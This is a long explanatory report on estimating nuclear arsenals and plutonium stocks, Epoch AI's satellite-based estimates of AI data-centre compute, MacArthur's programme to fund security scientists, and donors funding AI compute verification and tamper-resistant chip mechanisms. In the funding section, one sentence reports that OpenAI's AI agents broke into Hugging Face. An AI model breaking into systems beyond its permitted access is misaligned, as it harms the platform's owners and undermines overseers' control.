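Many other publications rely on these figures, so a number that appears in several of them usually comes from a single estimate. The yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, prints both groups' estimates, and the FAS team writes the yearbook's tables of nuclear forces. Norwegian People's Aid works with FAS on an annual survey, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year running. Cordesman (2023) used the FAS counts in a long comparison of nuclear forces, published by a Washington think tank, but warned that many such estimates are dated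 or rest on uncertain sources.

### Counting warheads from outside

Thomas Cochran of NRDC and William Arkin published an unauthorised estimate of the American arsenal in 1984. Alarmed officials called them in to ask where they got the numbers, according to Ploughshares Fund's *Disclosure of Nuclear Numbers Reveals Accuracy of NGO Experts*. Robert Norris also worked on the estimates, which Hans Kristensen and three colleagues now continue at FAS.

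Kristensen and Matt Korda explain their methods in a guide for SIPRI. They read budgets, treaty documents, declassified intelligence and testimony to parliaments, study commercial satellite images, and talk privately to officials. They don't take official statements at face value, since a military agency may exaggerate an enemy's arsenal to win a larger budget. For example, they were wary of American warnings around 2020 that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade, because similar forecasts had proved too high. Those warnings now look more plausible, since FAS puts the Chinese stockpile at 620 warheads, up from the 240 or so that Kristensen and Norris estimated in 2010.

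An arsenal is easiest to count from its launchers. Kristensen (2010), in *Britain Discloses Size of Nuclear Stockpile*, worked through the British case. Britain had four missile submarines, but one was always in refit. The other three could each carry 16 missiles, with up to three warheads on each missile:

3 × 16 × 3 = 144

Spares and warheads in maintenance are much harder to see. Kristensen and Norris had estimated a total of 200 British warheads before the government announced a stockpile of up to 225.

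A cruder method is to divide a country's stock of fissile material by the amount in one bomb. Kristensen and Korda avoid this because governments keep some material in reserve. For Israel, the method commonly gives estimates of 200 to 400 warheads. They think 90 is more likely, based on leaked American intelligence and the number of aircraft and missiles Israel has for delivering the weapons.

### Checks against official figures

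In May 2010 the Obama administration published the size of the American stockpile for every year back to 1962. The official fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), gave 5,113 warheads for September 2009. Kristensen acknowledged in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that he and his colleagues had estimated about 5,200 that February, which was less than 2 percent too high. Ploughshares, which had funded Cochran for over twenty years, preferred to cite a later estimate of 5,100, which was 13 too low.

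Outsiders have had a few more chances to compare:

| Disclosure | Outside estimate | Official figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, American stockpile | 5,200 | 5,113 |
| 2010, British stockpile | 200 | 225 |
| 2021, American stockpile | 3,800 | 3,750 |
| 2024, American stockpile | 3,708 | 3,748 |
| 2024, retired American warheads | 1,336 | about 2,000 |

The 2010 American figure was the hardest test because the analysts had no recent official total to start from. *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* and *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*, both from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), report the two later checks. That later work was useful but much easier, because FAS could start from the last disclosure and adjust it for a few years of changes.

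FAS's estimate of retired American warheads was a third too low because it had assumed that the government was dismantling them faster than it was. In 2023 the government dismantled only 69, the fewest since 1994. Yet the 2026 count by Kristensen and colleagues includes only 1,342 retired American warheads. If there were about 2,000 in September 2023, the government would have had to dismantle roughly 300 a year to reach that number. Unless it did, the American and world totals are both several hundred too low.

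All these checks come from two of the more open governments. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have never published a total, so nobody can say how accurate the estimates for those countries are.

### Estimating plutonium from reactor heat

A reactor that makes plutonium also makes heat, and the two are closely related. Splitting about a gram of uranium releases one megawatt-day of heat, or a megawatt of power for a day. Some of the spare neutrons turn uranium-238, the common isotope, into plutonium. A reactor burning natural uranium to make weapons material yields roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. Running at full power for 70 percent of the year, a 40-megawatt reactor would produce:

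40 × 365 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 9,200 grams

That is about 9 kilograms, enough for one bomb if each uses 8 kilograms, or two if each uses 4 kilograms, the amount IPFM assumes for the average Soviet test device.

India's CIRUS reactor, which made the plutonium for the country's 1974 explosion, was this size. IPFM's *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* estimates that it made only 4.4 to 7.1 kilograms of plutonium a year. Indian officials had reported that CIRUS was available more than 70 percent of the time, but an available reactor may be running at half power, so IPFM calculated its output at 40 and 65 percent of the maximum. The figures also imply a yield of only about 0.75 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. The yield depends on the fuel and on how long it stays in the reactor, because neutrons split some of the new plutonium before anyone can remove it.

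Analysts also have to know how powerful the reactor is, and at Dimona in Israel they do not. The International Atomic Energy Agency lists it at 26 megawatts. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who leaked notes and photographs to a British newspaper in 1986, reported that the plant extracted 36 kilograms of plutonium a year. IPFM worked backwards from this, using 270 days of operation a year and a calculated yield of 0.96 grams per megawatt-day:

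36,000 ÷ (270 × 0.96) ≈ 139 megawatts

But satellite photographs from 1971 and 2002 show the same two cooling towers. Some analysts think this shows that Israel never raised the reactor's power much, although it could have replaced the equipment inside the towers. IPFM considered five possible histories of the reactor and dismissed the one with the lowest output, in which the power never exceeded 40 megawatts and Israel made under 500 kilograms of plutonium by 2010. From the other four, it estimated 800 kilograms, give or take 125.

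For Russia, IPFM added up the output of each production reactor, year by year, using historical documents and memoirs that had appeared since the Cold War. The total was 145 tonnes. It didn't know exactly how fast Soviet engineers had raised the reactors' power, which might put the total out by 5 tonnes, or how high they had raised it, which might add another 6. Start-up delays and accidents mattered much less. If these errors are independent, they partly cancel:

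√(5² + 6² + 0.3² + 0.75²) ≈ 8 tonnes

If they all went in the same direction, the total would be out by 12 tonnes.

An error range allows only for the mistakes that analysts have thought of. In 2010 IPFM estimated that China had 1.8 tonnes of weapons plutonium, give or take half a tonne. Its current estimate is about 3 tonnes, well above that range, yet it does not list China among the countries still making fissile material for weapons. The first estimate was therefore probably too low. IPFM had assumed that China's two production reactors were each designed for 250 megawatts, whereas earlier analysts had thought one was twice as powerful as the other.

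### Epoch AI and the size of data centres

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has been Epoch AI's largest backer for most of Epoch's history. Unlike UCS, Epoch also takes money from companies in the industry it studies. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of mathematical ability in AI models, and Epoch disclosed this only after launching the test.

Epoch estimates the size of data centres partly from their cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The nuclear analysts had found cooling towers a poor guide to a reactor's power. IPFM could conclude only that one of China's production reactors had a power of between 70 and 660 megawatts, based on the size of six towers at the site. Epoch has more evidence, including company announcements and data on the supply and efficiency of chips.

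Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a site in Inner Mongolia where the Chinese company Huawei runs its own AI chips. Epoch's analysts used satellite images to follow the construction of each building, identified the ones meant for AI by their cooling capacity, and then looked for signs of use. In March 2026 one building had cooling towers but no visible water vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so they did not count it. By May they could see cars parked outside and coloured streaks from moving fans, so they counted it.

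By August 2026 they estimated that the site's computing equipment could draw 170 megawatts. To convert power into computing capacity, they had to judge which chips Huawei had installed and how efficient they were. They express the result in H100-equivalents, dividing the chips' peak number of operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip:

(1.6 × 10²⁰) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 81,000

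In November 2026 Epoch estimated that Horinger had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 had roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

The Horinger figure could easily be wrong by a third. Epoch assumes that about 76 percent of the space for chips is in use, a rate reported for the whole development zone rather than Huawei's buildings. If Huawei had filled every rack, the site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents, or 9 percent of Colossus 2. Peak operations per second are also an imperfect measure, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit to estimate China's total and cautions readers about the unit's limits.

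One site reveals little about a country that may spread its chips over many sites. Epoch AI has also compared how much computing power Huawei and Nvidia can produce, based on the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. It expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei's output of computing power would then be about 1 percent of Nvidia's (1 ÷ 99). If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

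### Objections to the estimates

The simplest criticism of these estimates is that they look more exact than they are. FAS publishes a world total of 12,187 warheads, although it thinks Russia dismantles between 50 and 200 a year, and it may have missed hundreds of retired American ones. Kristensen and colleagues answer that they describe the uncertainty in words, country by country. But few people who copy the total also copy the notes, and FAS would do better to print ranges, as IPFM often does. Official figures are also inexact. When the US Department of Energy compared its plutonium records with its measured stocks in 1996, it could not account for 2.8 tonnes.

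The precision an estimate needs depends on the question. An error of several hundred warheads does not change the conclusion that Russia and the United States own most of the world's arsenal. Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2 whether its share is 7 percent or 9. But estimates this rough would be of little use for a treaty with a limit of a few hundred warheads.

American officials have also argued that publishing stockpile numbers could help adversaries. According to Kristensen's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Secrecy And Confusion*, they reasoned that if the United States cut its deployed weapons to 1,000 or fewer, Russia or China might secretly build up, and would gain from knowing how many warheads the Americans held in reserve. Kristensen replied that if he and his colleagues could estimate the stockpile to within 10 to 100 warheads, Russia and China could too, and that secrecy encourages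 each side to plan for the worst. This is a good answer for national totals but a weaker one for the locations of missile bases or data centres. A large government can find those with its own satellites, but a saboteur might learn them from a website.

The most serious problem is that outside analysts still depend on what governments and companies reveal, and governments are revealing less. Britain stopped publishing operational warhead numbers in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal. The United States and Russia stopped exchanging data under New START in 2023, and the treaty has since expired. China has not reported its civilian plutonium since 2016. Most of what other countries do report has to be taken on trust. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) lists 379 tonnes of declared civilian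 plutonium, of which international safeguards cover only about 146 tonnes.

Satellite images reduce this dependence, since it is harder for a government to hide a building than to withhold a number. Korda was one of the analysts who discovered that China was building large fields of missile silos. But governments can restrict images too. A 1996 American law barred companies from releasing pictures of Israel sharper than those commonly sold elsewhere, and in 2000 one company had to blur its image of Dimona from a resolution of one metre to two. Cooling towers are still visible at two metres, but the moving fans that Epoch looks for might not be.

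## MacArthur's $50 million programme to create posts for scientists

Physicists usually need years to learn to estimate another country's plutonium stocks or design a warhead inspection, and by 2003 few Americans outside government were starting to learn. The scientists whom the Manhattan Project had drawn into arms control were retiring or dying. Judith Reppy of Cornell's peace studies programme told Physics Today that the programme had no doctoral students working on nuclear weapons. Frank von Hippel knew of no new faculty post in the field at any American university since the end of the Cold War.

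The MacArthur Foundation tried to replace that generation with its Science, Technology and Security Initiative (the STS initiative), launched in 2003 with about $50 million to spend over six years. It said the money would help create 10 tenured posts at American universities and 100 positions for mid-career scientists and postdoctoral researchers.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Rethinking Global Security* (2004), a newsletter about the initiative, gives an example of how such scientists can be useful. In August 1997 the US government accused Russia of breaking the nuclear test ban because seismometers had picked up signals from near an old Soviet test site. Seismologists outside government examined the data and published findings that the signals came from an undersea earthquake, and the government withdrew the accusation. Von Hippel thought that without these seismologists the US government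 would have faced new pressure to resume its own tests.

### Tenure as the obstacle

Young scientists had good reasons to stay away from policy work. Reppy said in the newsletter that at many universities anyone interested in policy got the message "Why aren't you in the lab?", and that people with families and mortgages took it seriously. Physics departments decide tenure mainly on physics research, and most did not count work on nuclear weapons policy. A fellowship postpones this problem for a year or two, after which someone who has spent the time on missile defence has to compete for jobs with people who spent it in the laboratory.

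Tenure also protects scientists who criticise policy. Kathleen Vogel, a specialist in biological weapons who took one of the new posts, had expected to work in government. In Arizona State University's *Defense policy researcher joins ASU's School for the Future of Innovation* (2020), she said she chose a university because it was somewhere "you can think and write what you want", and some of her work was critical of policy.

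MacArthur had asked the universities for ideas on helping young and mid-career scientists into the field. According to Physics Today, Georgia Tech suggested a tenured post, and Cornell, Princeton, Illinois and Carnegie Mellon also decided to use their grants for one. The universities agreed to keep paying for the posts if MacArthur stopped after three years. The arrangement was attractive for the foundation because a three-year grant might start a thirty-year career, but it let each university decide whom to hire and what to do with the post when that person left.

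### Where the money went

Nine American universities shared the first round of grants. In March 2003 Physics Today listed awards that add up to $10.4 million and reported that they would create five tenured posts. By August the foundation had announced $12.4 million and ten posts for the same nine universities.

MIT and Princeton account for the extra $2 million. MIT's grant had grown from $707,000 to $2.1 million, and Princeton's from $1.35 million to $1.95 million. Princeton's increase equals the $600,000 that the MacArthur Foundation had already given SGS for work on nuclear arms control and proliferation in Russia, so the August total seems to include older money. The rise from five posts to ten is harder to explain. The August announcement mentions two posts at Princeton and one each at Cornell and Georgia Tech. Illinois hoped for up to three, according to the University of Illinois'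 *MacArthur Foundation funds three-year $1.35 million grant to ACDIS*. If Carnegie Mellon planned one, the total is eight at most.

The universities received a little over half of the first-round money. Another $7.7 million went to 17 policy institutes and projects, including $1.2 million for FAS and $641,000 for UCS. About $2.1 million went abroad. King's College London received $1.2 million of that to set up a science and security programme in its war studies department, and the rest paid for training and conferences in Russia and China. The Russian and Chinese grants were small, at $48,000 to $600,000 each, but Pavel Podvig, a missile specialist in Moscow, valued them partly as an endorsement of independent expertise in a country where people doubted that such expertise could influence the government.

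MacArthur also paid the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) to run the Center for Science, Technology and Security Policy in Washington. Its first director was Norman Neureiter, a former science adviser to Secretary of State Colin Powell. In Physics Today's *Neureiter Is Director of AAAS Security Policy Center* (2004), the head of AAAS described the centre as "one-stop shopping" for officials who needed a scientific answer. They would be able to telephone the centre instead of finding the right expert themselves.

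The initiative also sent established scientists into government. MacArthur and Carnegie both supported the Jefferson Science Fellows, tenured professors who spent a year at the State Department and then remained on call for five more. Because they already had tenure, the need to earn it did not keep them from policy work. Sixteen had served by 2007.

### The 2007 review

In 2007 MacArthur asked George Lopez of Notre Dame and David Hart of George Mason University to review the programme. Hart had some connection to it, since the reviewers credited George Mason experts, among others, with helping to cut the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership's budget. But they were much more critical of the university programmes than of that campaign.

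According to the MacArthur Foundation, the initiative was expected to reach only 60 to 70 percent of its target of 100 new professionals, and was thought to have overestimated how many faculty posts it could create. The target was also fairly loose, because in 2003 the foundation was counting "positions", and at most of the universities the positions for mid-career scientists lasted between three months and a year. For example, a chemist who spent one summer working on nuclear smuggling before returning to chemistry would have filled one.

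The reviewers were sceptical that science and engineering departments were a good place for junior scholars in the field, and thought even tenured scholars might be uncomfortable there. Public policy schools seemed more promising, but they had not committed to many new posts. Graduate students had noticed the shortage of permanent jobs, and many doubted they could stay in academic research.

Some of the scientists left universities for think tanks and campaign groups. The reviewers explained that a science doctorate remains a useful credential in policy circles long after its holder stops doing research, whereas universities expect new results. MacArthur had set out to build a community of university scientists, but it was also training people to leave science. This was hardly a failure for the purpose of checking official claims, since organisations outside universities, such as FAS and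 UCS, also need technical staff.

Even the number of students the initiative supported is uncertain. The reviewers found that it had directly supported about three dozen graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. In the same year, Jonathan Fanton, MacArthur's president, told grantees that it had supported more than 150. The reviewers were probably counting only people whose stipends MacArthur paid. At Georgia Tech alone, 23 scientists and engineers attended the programme's seminar between January 2006 and March 2007, and MacArthur expected its second grant to Carnegie Mellon to involve 26 doctoral researchers.

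According to Georgia Tech's *Fourth Annual Report of the Sam Nunn Security Program* (2007), most fellows were doctoral students who kept up their own research while taking a two-semester course on security policy. In a 2006 exercise, a team playing the National Security Council had to brief Kim Myong Gil, a North Korean diplomat, on its plan for dealing with his country's nuclear weapons. Fellows also spent a week in Washington visiting the CIA, the State Department and the agency that makes American warheads. This was a good introduction to how government works, but it would not have taught an aerospace engineer to estimate a plutonium stockpile. SGS taught that skill by having fellows work on such problems for a year or more.

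The Georgia Tech fellows also heard a speaker from Coca-Cola on water shortages, and one of the four research projects in MacArthur's second grant led to a proposal for using information technology in Liberia's truth and reconciliation commission. The reviewers thought the initiative as a whole was spreading its experts too thinly. It was strongest on nuclear and space weapons, which MacArthur had supported for years. Five grantees, including FAS, Cornell and Princeton, had joined the debate about the misuse of biotechnology, but the policymakers the reviewers interviewed did not regard them as central to it. MacArthur had less to build on in biotechnology, because biologists had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project veterans and much of the relevant expertise was in private companies.

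Most university grantees had "negligible impact" on policy, which the reviewers blamed on a lack of skill and interest in publicity. The Washington office was supposed to help with this, but it was better at bringing research to officials than at telling researchers what officials needed, and prominent scientists who had their own contacts ignored it. The reviewers also concluded that no outside body could supply experts at short notice on urgent questions, as AAAS had more or less promised to do in 2004, because policymakers trusted people they already knew. The office did better with slower work, such as a panel of scientists whose report on a proposed new warhead came out in April 2007, shortly before the House voted to reduce the warhead's funding.

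The MacArthur Foundation's *American Association for the Advancement of Science* lists grants totalling $5.13 million. The last, awarded in 2008, ran for less than six years.

### The cost of a specialist

Dividing the whole budget by the number of new professionals whom the reviewers expected gives a rough upper limit on what MacArthur paid for each:

$50 million ÷ 70 ≈ $710,000

$50 million ÷ 60 ≈ $830,000

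These figures overstate the cost because they count all the spending as recruitment. The $50 million also paid for the Washington office, the policy institutes, the centres abroad and much research by people already in the field. The 2003 grants to American universities and nearly $8 million in renewals for Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Princeton and Georgia Tech came to about $20.4 million, or between $290,000 and $340,000 for each new professional. This money also funded research, but the total leaves out any later grants to the other five universities, so total university spending could be higher.

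MacArthur also paid only part of the cost. The universities agreed to cover tuition and release professors from some teaching, and a tenured professor's salary over a career would far exceed the grant that started the post.

A bigger problem is that some of these people would have worked on security policy anyway. Fanton had asked the reviewers whether MacArthur had built something new or was "mainly supporting good work that was already underway". They judged that the community of experts would have been weaker without the grants, since other funders had left and nobody had replaced them. This is believable, but it does not show how many of the 60 or 70 entered the field because of MacArthur. If half would have done so anyway, the cost of each additional person doubles.

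### What became of the tenured posts

Three of the ten promised posts went to people who can be named, and a fourth very probably did:

| University | Faculty posts planned | Appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | 2 | Christopher Chyba, 2005 |
| Cornell | 1 | Kathleen Vogel, by 2006 |
| Georgia Tech | 1, then a second | Michael Best, by 2006; probably Margaret Kosal, 2007 |
| Illinois | Up to 3 | None identified |
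| Carnegie Mellon | At least 1 | None identified |

Princeton made the most eminent appointment. The Daily Princetonian's *Science, security program gets $2.2m* (2006) credits MacArthur's earlier grant with enabling SGS to recruit Chyba, who became its co-director and divided his time between the policy school and the astrophysics department. His appointment does little to answer the reviewers' doubts about science departments, because he was already an established planetary scientist and the astronomers had their own reasons to want him. Princeton Weekly Bulletin's *Balancing act* (2006) mentions that he had calculated the saltiness of an ocean on one of Jupiter's moons. A young physicist whose only publications were on warhead verification would have been much harder to place.

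Chyba had also been working on security for years. He had served on the White House staff under Clinton. He came to Princeton from Stanford, where he had co-directed a security centre that was receiving $1.35 million from the STS initiative. MacArthur had created a post but filled it by moving an expert from one grantee to another. Princeton University's *Christopher F. Chyba* still lists him as a professor in both subjects, so the university has kept its promise for at least one of its two posts.

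Cornell put Vogel in its department of science and technology studies, whose members study how science works and affects society. It also used the grant for a senior research position, which went to George Lewis, an expert on missile defence. Reppy told The Cornell Daily Sun (*Grant for Peace Studies Renewed*, 2006) that these two jobs were the most important new things MacArthur's money had made possible.

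Vogel had left Cornell by 2020, when she joined Arizona State, but Cornell seems to have kept her post. Limn's *Rebecca Slayton* describes Slayton, who has written a history of the arguments over missile defence, as an assistant professor shared between the same department and the renamed peace programme. According to the bookseller Abbey's listing for *Democratizing Cryptography*, she later became an associate professor, a rank that usually comes with tenure. Cornell more likely hired her to fill Vogel's post than created a second one like it.

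MacArthur had described Georgia Tech's first post as a job dealing with weapons of mass destruction, including the security of dangerous materials and the spread of missiles. The university kept the title but changed the subject. It gave the post to Michael Best, who studied information technology in developing countries and did not yet have tenure, according to Georgia Tech's *Sam Nunn School Receives MacArthur Foundation Grant*. Best may have been an excellent appointment for Georgia Tech, but his field was far from the Manhattan Project physicists' work on arms control.

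The school was about to start searching for a second post in 2006, and Kosal arrived the following year. Kosal trained as a chemist and works on reducing the threat from weapons of mass destruction, a background much closer to what MacArthur had wanted. Kosal also directs the fellowship programme. Georgia Tech reports that Kosal's research has since received money from the US Army and from defence and intelligence agencies. MacArthur had wanted advice independent of government, but its grant could only start the post, so the holder had to look elsewhere for research money. A tenured professor can still criticise the agencies that make such grants.

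At Illinois, Clifford Singer had expected the MacArthur grant to secure the university's place among the leading programmes for a quarter of a century. The posts were to be in engineering and the chemical and life sciences, the kind of departments the reviewers later warned about. ACDIS's own *History* praises each director's work and names MacArthur among more than twenty funders, but mentions no new faculty post. Most of the directors who followed Singer came from existing departments such as mathematics, geography and physics. The programme has lasted, and in 2024 it appointed Angela Di Fulvio, a nuclear engineer, as director (University of Illinois, *Prof. Di Fulvio is the new Director of ACDIS*, 2024).

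Carnegie Mellon may have decided it didn't need a new post because its department of engineering and public policy already employed engineers to work on policy. The MacArthur Foundation's *Carnegie Mellon University, Department of Engineering and Public Policy* describes the grants to the department as support for research and training.

Three or four appointments is well short of the ten promised. But the posts at Princeton and Georgia Tech, and probably the one at Cornell, have outlasted MacArthur's departure from the field, and the foundation stopped paying for them long ago. Fellowships, by contrast, need new money every year. MacArthur could have made the posts more permanent by giving fewer universities enough to endow a chair, with a written description of its subject. But each post would have cost much more, and the foundation would have lost most of its influence over the work once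 it had paid.

### The Physicists Coalition

SGS later tried a cheaper way to bring scientists into the field. In September 2019 it won a two-year grant from the American Physical Society's Innovation Fund to renew American physicists' interest in nuclear weapons, according to Princeton University's *Project to build a diverse coalition of researchers to confront nuclear dangers* (2019). Carnegie's 2020 grant also went to this work, which became the Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction.

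The coalition avoids the problem of tenure because its physicists keep their existing jobs. Its organisers began by speaking at universities, laboratories and conferences about the world's arsenals, new weapons and the effects of nuclear explosions. Stewart Prager, a former director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory who led the project, told Tawanda Johnson of the American Physical Society that he wanted informed physicists to press for steps to reduce the nuclear threat. A physics department may host a talk by an arms control specialist even if it would never hire one, and tenured physicists in other fields can write to their senators without risking their jobs.

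Carnegie Corporation of New York does not publish the size of its grant, so outsiders cannot compare its cost per person with MacArthur's. It must be far lower, because the coalition pays for travel, organisers and a few fellows instead of salaries for its nearly 1,000 members. But its members also have different skills. Most could explain a technical finding to a member of Congress, but very few could have calculated how much plutonium a redesigned Iranian reactor would make, and the coalition's talks do not train them to do so.

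The coalition's purpose is also more openly political. MacArthur's president had spoken of "reliable, independent advice", while the coalition's founders wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Once More Into the Breach* that they were organising physicists for arms control advocacy. They believed physicists had inherited a special credibility on nuclear weapons, "perhaps more than we deserve". Using this credibility to lobby Congress may weaken it, as UCS's critics argued in the 1980s. The physical society faced the same problem in 1987, when its council added political opinions to a technical study of missile defence.

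The coalition still depends on specialists to supply its facts, and many of them belong to the generation that MacArthur wanted to replace. *The Increasing Peril of Nuclear Weapons*, by Prager, Fetter and colleagues, argued in 2020 that the pandemic had caught the world unprepared and that nobody could prepare for a nuclear war. Steve Fetter had measured the *Slava*'s warhead in 1989. His co-authors included von Hippel, a co-founder of SGS, and Sébastien Philippe, one of the younger contributors, who had tested the zero-knowledge method at Princeton. The American Physical Society supported the coalition's plan to recruit up to four early-career fellows for 2020 and 2021.

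Carnegie has since resumed funding specialists. In April 2025 a group of funders led by Carnegie promised $10.2 million for expertise on nuclear weapons, particularly on reducing risks and on the effects of AI and space technology, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is about a fifth of the STS initiative's budget, before adjusting for more than twenty years of inflation.

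## Who funds technical AI governance and compute verification

In two funding rounds, donors have publicly set aside about $6 million to $14 million for compute verification, roughly as much as Carnegie's group of funders promised for expertise on nuclear weapons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to a few wealthy donors, announced about $4.1 million in 2024. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, later expected to award between $2 million and $10 million. Funders have probably paid for more of this work under broader headings such as AI safety, where outsiders cannot identify it.

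The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported in 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide worked on technical AI verification, and it considered that count optimistic.

### The large funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the richest funder interested in the subject. It was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview with its chief executive, Alexander Berger. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, and much of it goes to global health and farm animal welfare.

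In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, more than twice the upper estimate for both verification rounds. But Redwood studies how AI systems behave, not where chips are or what their owners run on them. OpenAI later asked Redwood and one other group to analyse how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Coefficient's long support for Epoch AI is closer to compute verification, as is the incubator it ran in 2026 for people who wanted to start or join organisations in the field.

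The Hewlett Foundation, which stopped funding nuclear security work in 2014, announced a new programme on emerging technology in July 2026. It aims to give $100 million by 2031 (Hewlett Foundation, 2026), or about $20 million a year, nearly six times what its nuclear programme gave in an average year. It had already announced $10 million in exploratory grants, to recipients including Stanford's Hoover Institution and Vanderbilt University, and planned another $10 million before the end of 2026.

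Hewlett wants its programme to protect power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks, help governments write rules, and reduce the dangers of new technology, starting with biotechnology and quantum computing. Compute verification could fit under helping governments write rules, but Hewlett did not mention it. Hewlett gave the programme an end date from the start, which it had failed to do with its nuclear grants.

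MacArthur has also moved into AI. In October 2025 it and nine other foundations announced Humanity AI, a joint commitment of $500 million over five years for broad subjects such as democracy, education and jobs. Hewlett and MacArthur both have long experience of funding arms control, but most of the money set aside for compute verification has come from donors who made their fortunes in technology.

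### What FAS does with its AI money

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has funded work at two organisations founded by Manhattan Project scientists. In September 2024 it gave the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) $1.5 million for an 18-month project on AI and global risk (FAS, *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus*, 2024). It also gave the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists $315,975 for articles on how AI developers gain power in politics and the military (FLI, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2025).

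The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) used its grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to bring experts together and publish reports on how AI might affect nuclear deterrence, biological weapons, cyber security and autonomous weapons. In May 2026 FAS and FLI marked the end of the project with a joint awards gala at the International Spy Museum in Washington (Federation of American Scientists 2026). The grant was worth about $1 million a year, a small part of FAS's income, so FAS could easily manage without it. But FAS is not well placed to criticise FLI's view of AI when the two give out awards together.

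The Federation of American Scientists also trains people to write policy proposals. More than 3,700 people applied to its fellowship programme in 2026, according to *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). One proposal from the new fellows is for federally funded research centres to test powerful AI models for the government, which would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year. These centres are allowed to do only limited outside work, so AI companies could not win their favour by hiring them.

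A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* collection comes closest to compute verification. It proposes a federal research consortium on making AI, including its hardware, reliable and secure. But this is all policy work, and FAS is not building or testing verification devices, as its members helped to do with warhead detectors in the 1980s.

### The 2024 FlexHEG round

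The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round paid for engineering to show that flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) were feasible. A FlexHEG is a proposed processor and tamper-resistant enclosure that would check an AI chip's work against agreed rules. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype; the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded; and Blake Borgeson, a biotechnology entrepreneur. They had planned to spend between $1 million and $4 million and ended up spending slightly more than $4 million.

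The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists these recommended grants, in thousands of dollars:

| Recipient | Type | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earendil (two projects) | Company | 1,229 | 0 | 113 | 1,342 |
| Amodo Design | Company | 1,094 | 0 | 135 | 1,229 |
| TamperSec | Company | 376 | 0 | 85 | 461 |
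| University of Southern California | University | 0 | 493 | 19 | 512 |
| Oregon State University | University | 0 | 254 | 17 | 271 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and UMass Amherst | Universities | 0 | 209 | 24 | 233 |
| Mila | Research institute | 0 | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| Center for AI Safety | Nonprofit | 0 | 21 | 1 | 22 |
| Total | | 2,699 | 1,000 | 400 | 4,099 |

The three companies received 74 percent of the money, while the universities and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, received about 25 percent. All of Tallinn's money went to companies, and all of FLI's went to universities and nonprofits. The fund does not explain this division. The reason may be legal, since a charity such as FLI can give to a university with less paperwork than to a business.

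Four advisers, two of them anonymous, judged the applications. Each estimated how much good an additional dollar would do at each applicant, then revised the estimates after discussion with the others. The donors decided how much to trust each adviser, a computer program combined these judgements into suggested grants, and the donors made final adjustments. The method favours a project that excites one adviser over one that everyone finds acceptable. This is a sensible way to fund an unproven technology, but a grant is little evidence of whether most experts think the idea will work.

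The fund labelled all the grants as general support, although it tied Earendil's to two named projects. This resembles the core support that SGS valued, but the recipients differ. SGS published its results and had nothing to sell. A company that hopes to sell security devices to chipmakers has some reason to keep its designs private, and more reason not to disclose a flaw. The fund's announcement includes no requirement that companies publish what they learn. But someone has to build the devices, and a university department would struggle to develop a reliable enclosure for a rack of AI chips.

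### Longview's call for proposals

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* invited proposals for changes to AI hardware, or to the software running on it, that would help verify how people use the chips. Longview strongly preferred applicants who would make their results public, but it was also open to funding companies with commercial plans. It also offered to pay separate teams to attack the devices to find weaknesses, either under contract or in competitions.

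Longview wanted mechanisms that would work with leading Nvidia chips within one to five years, preferably through a software update or an added part instead of a new chip design. Applicants began with a statement of no more than 300 words. Longview aimed to respond to these statements within a month and to decide on full applications within three months. Individuals and companies from any country could apply, and Longview offered to help promising applicants find collaborators.

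Longview's most ambitious idea was a new research organisation that would employ its own engineers and produce working FlexHEGs within two to three years. Longview thought it might start the organisation with a grant of $2 million to $10 million, the same range it gave for the entire call. If both figures described one budget, funding the organisation in full would have used all of it.

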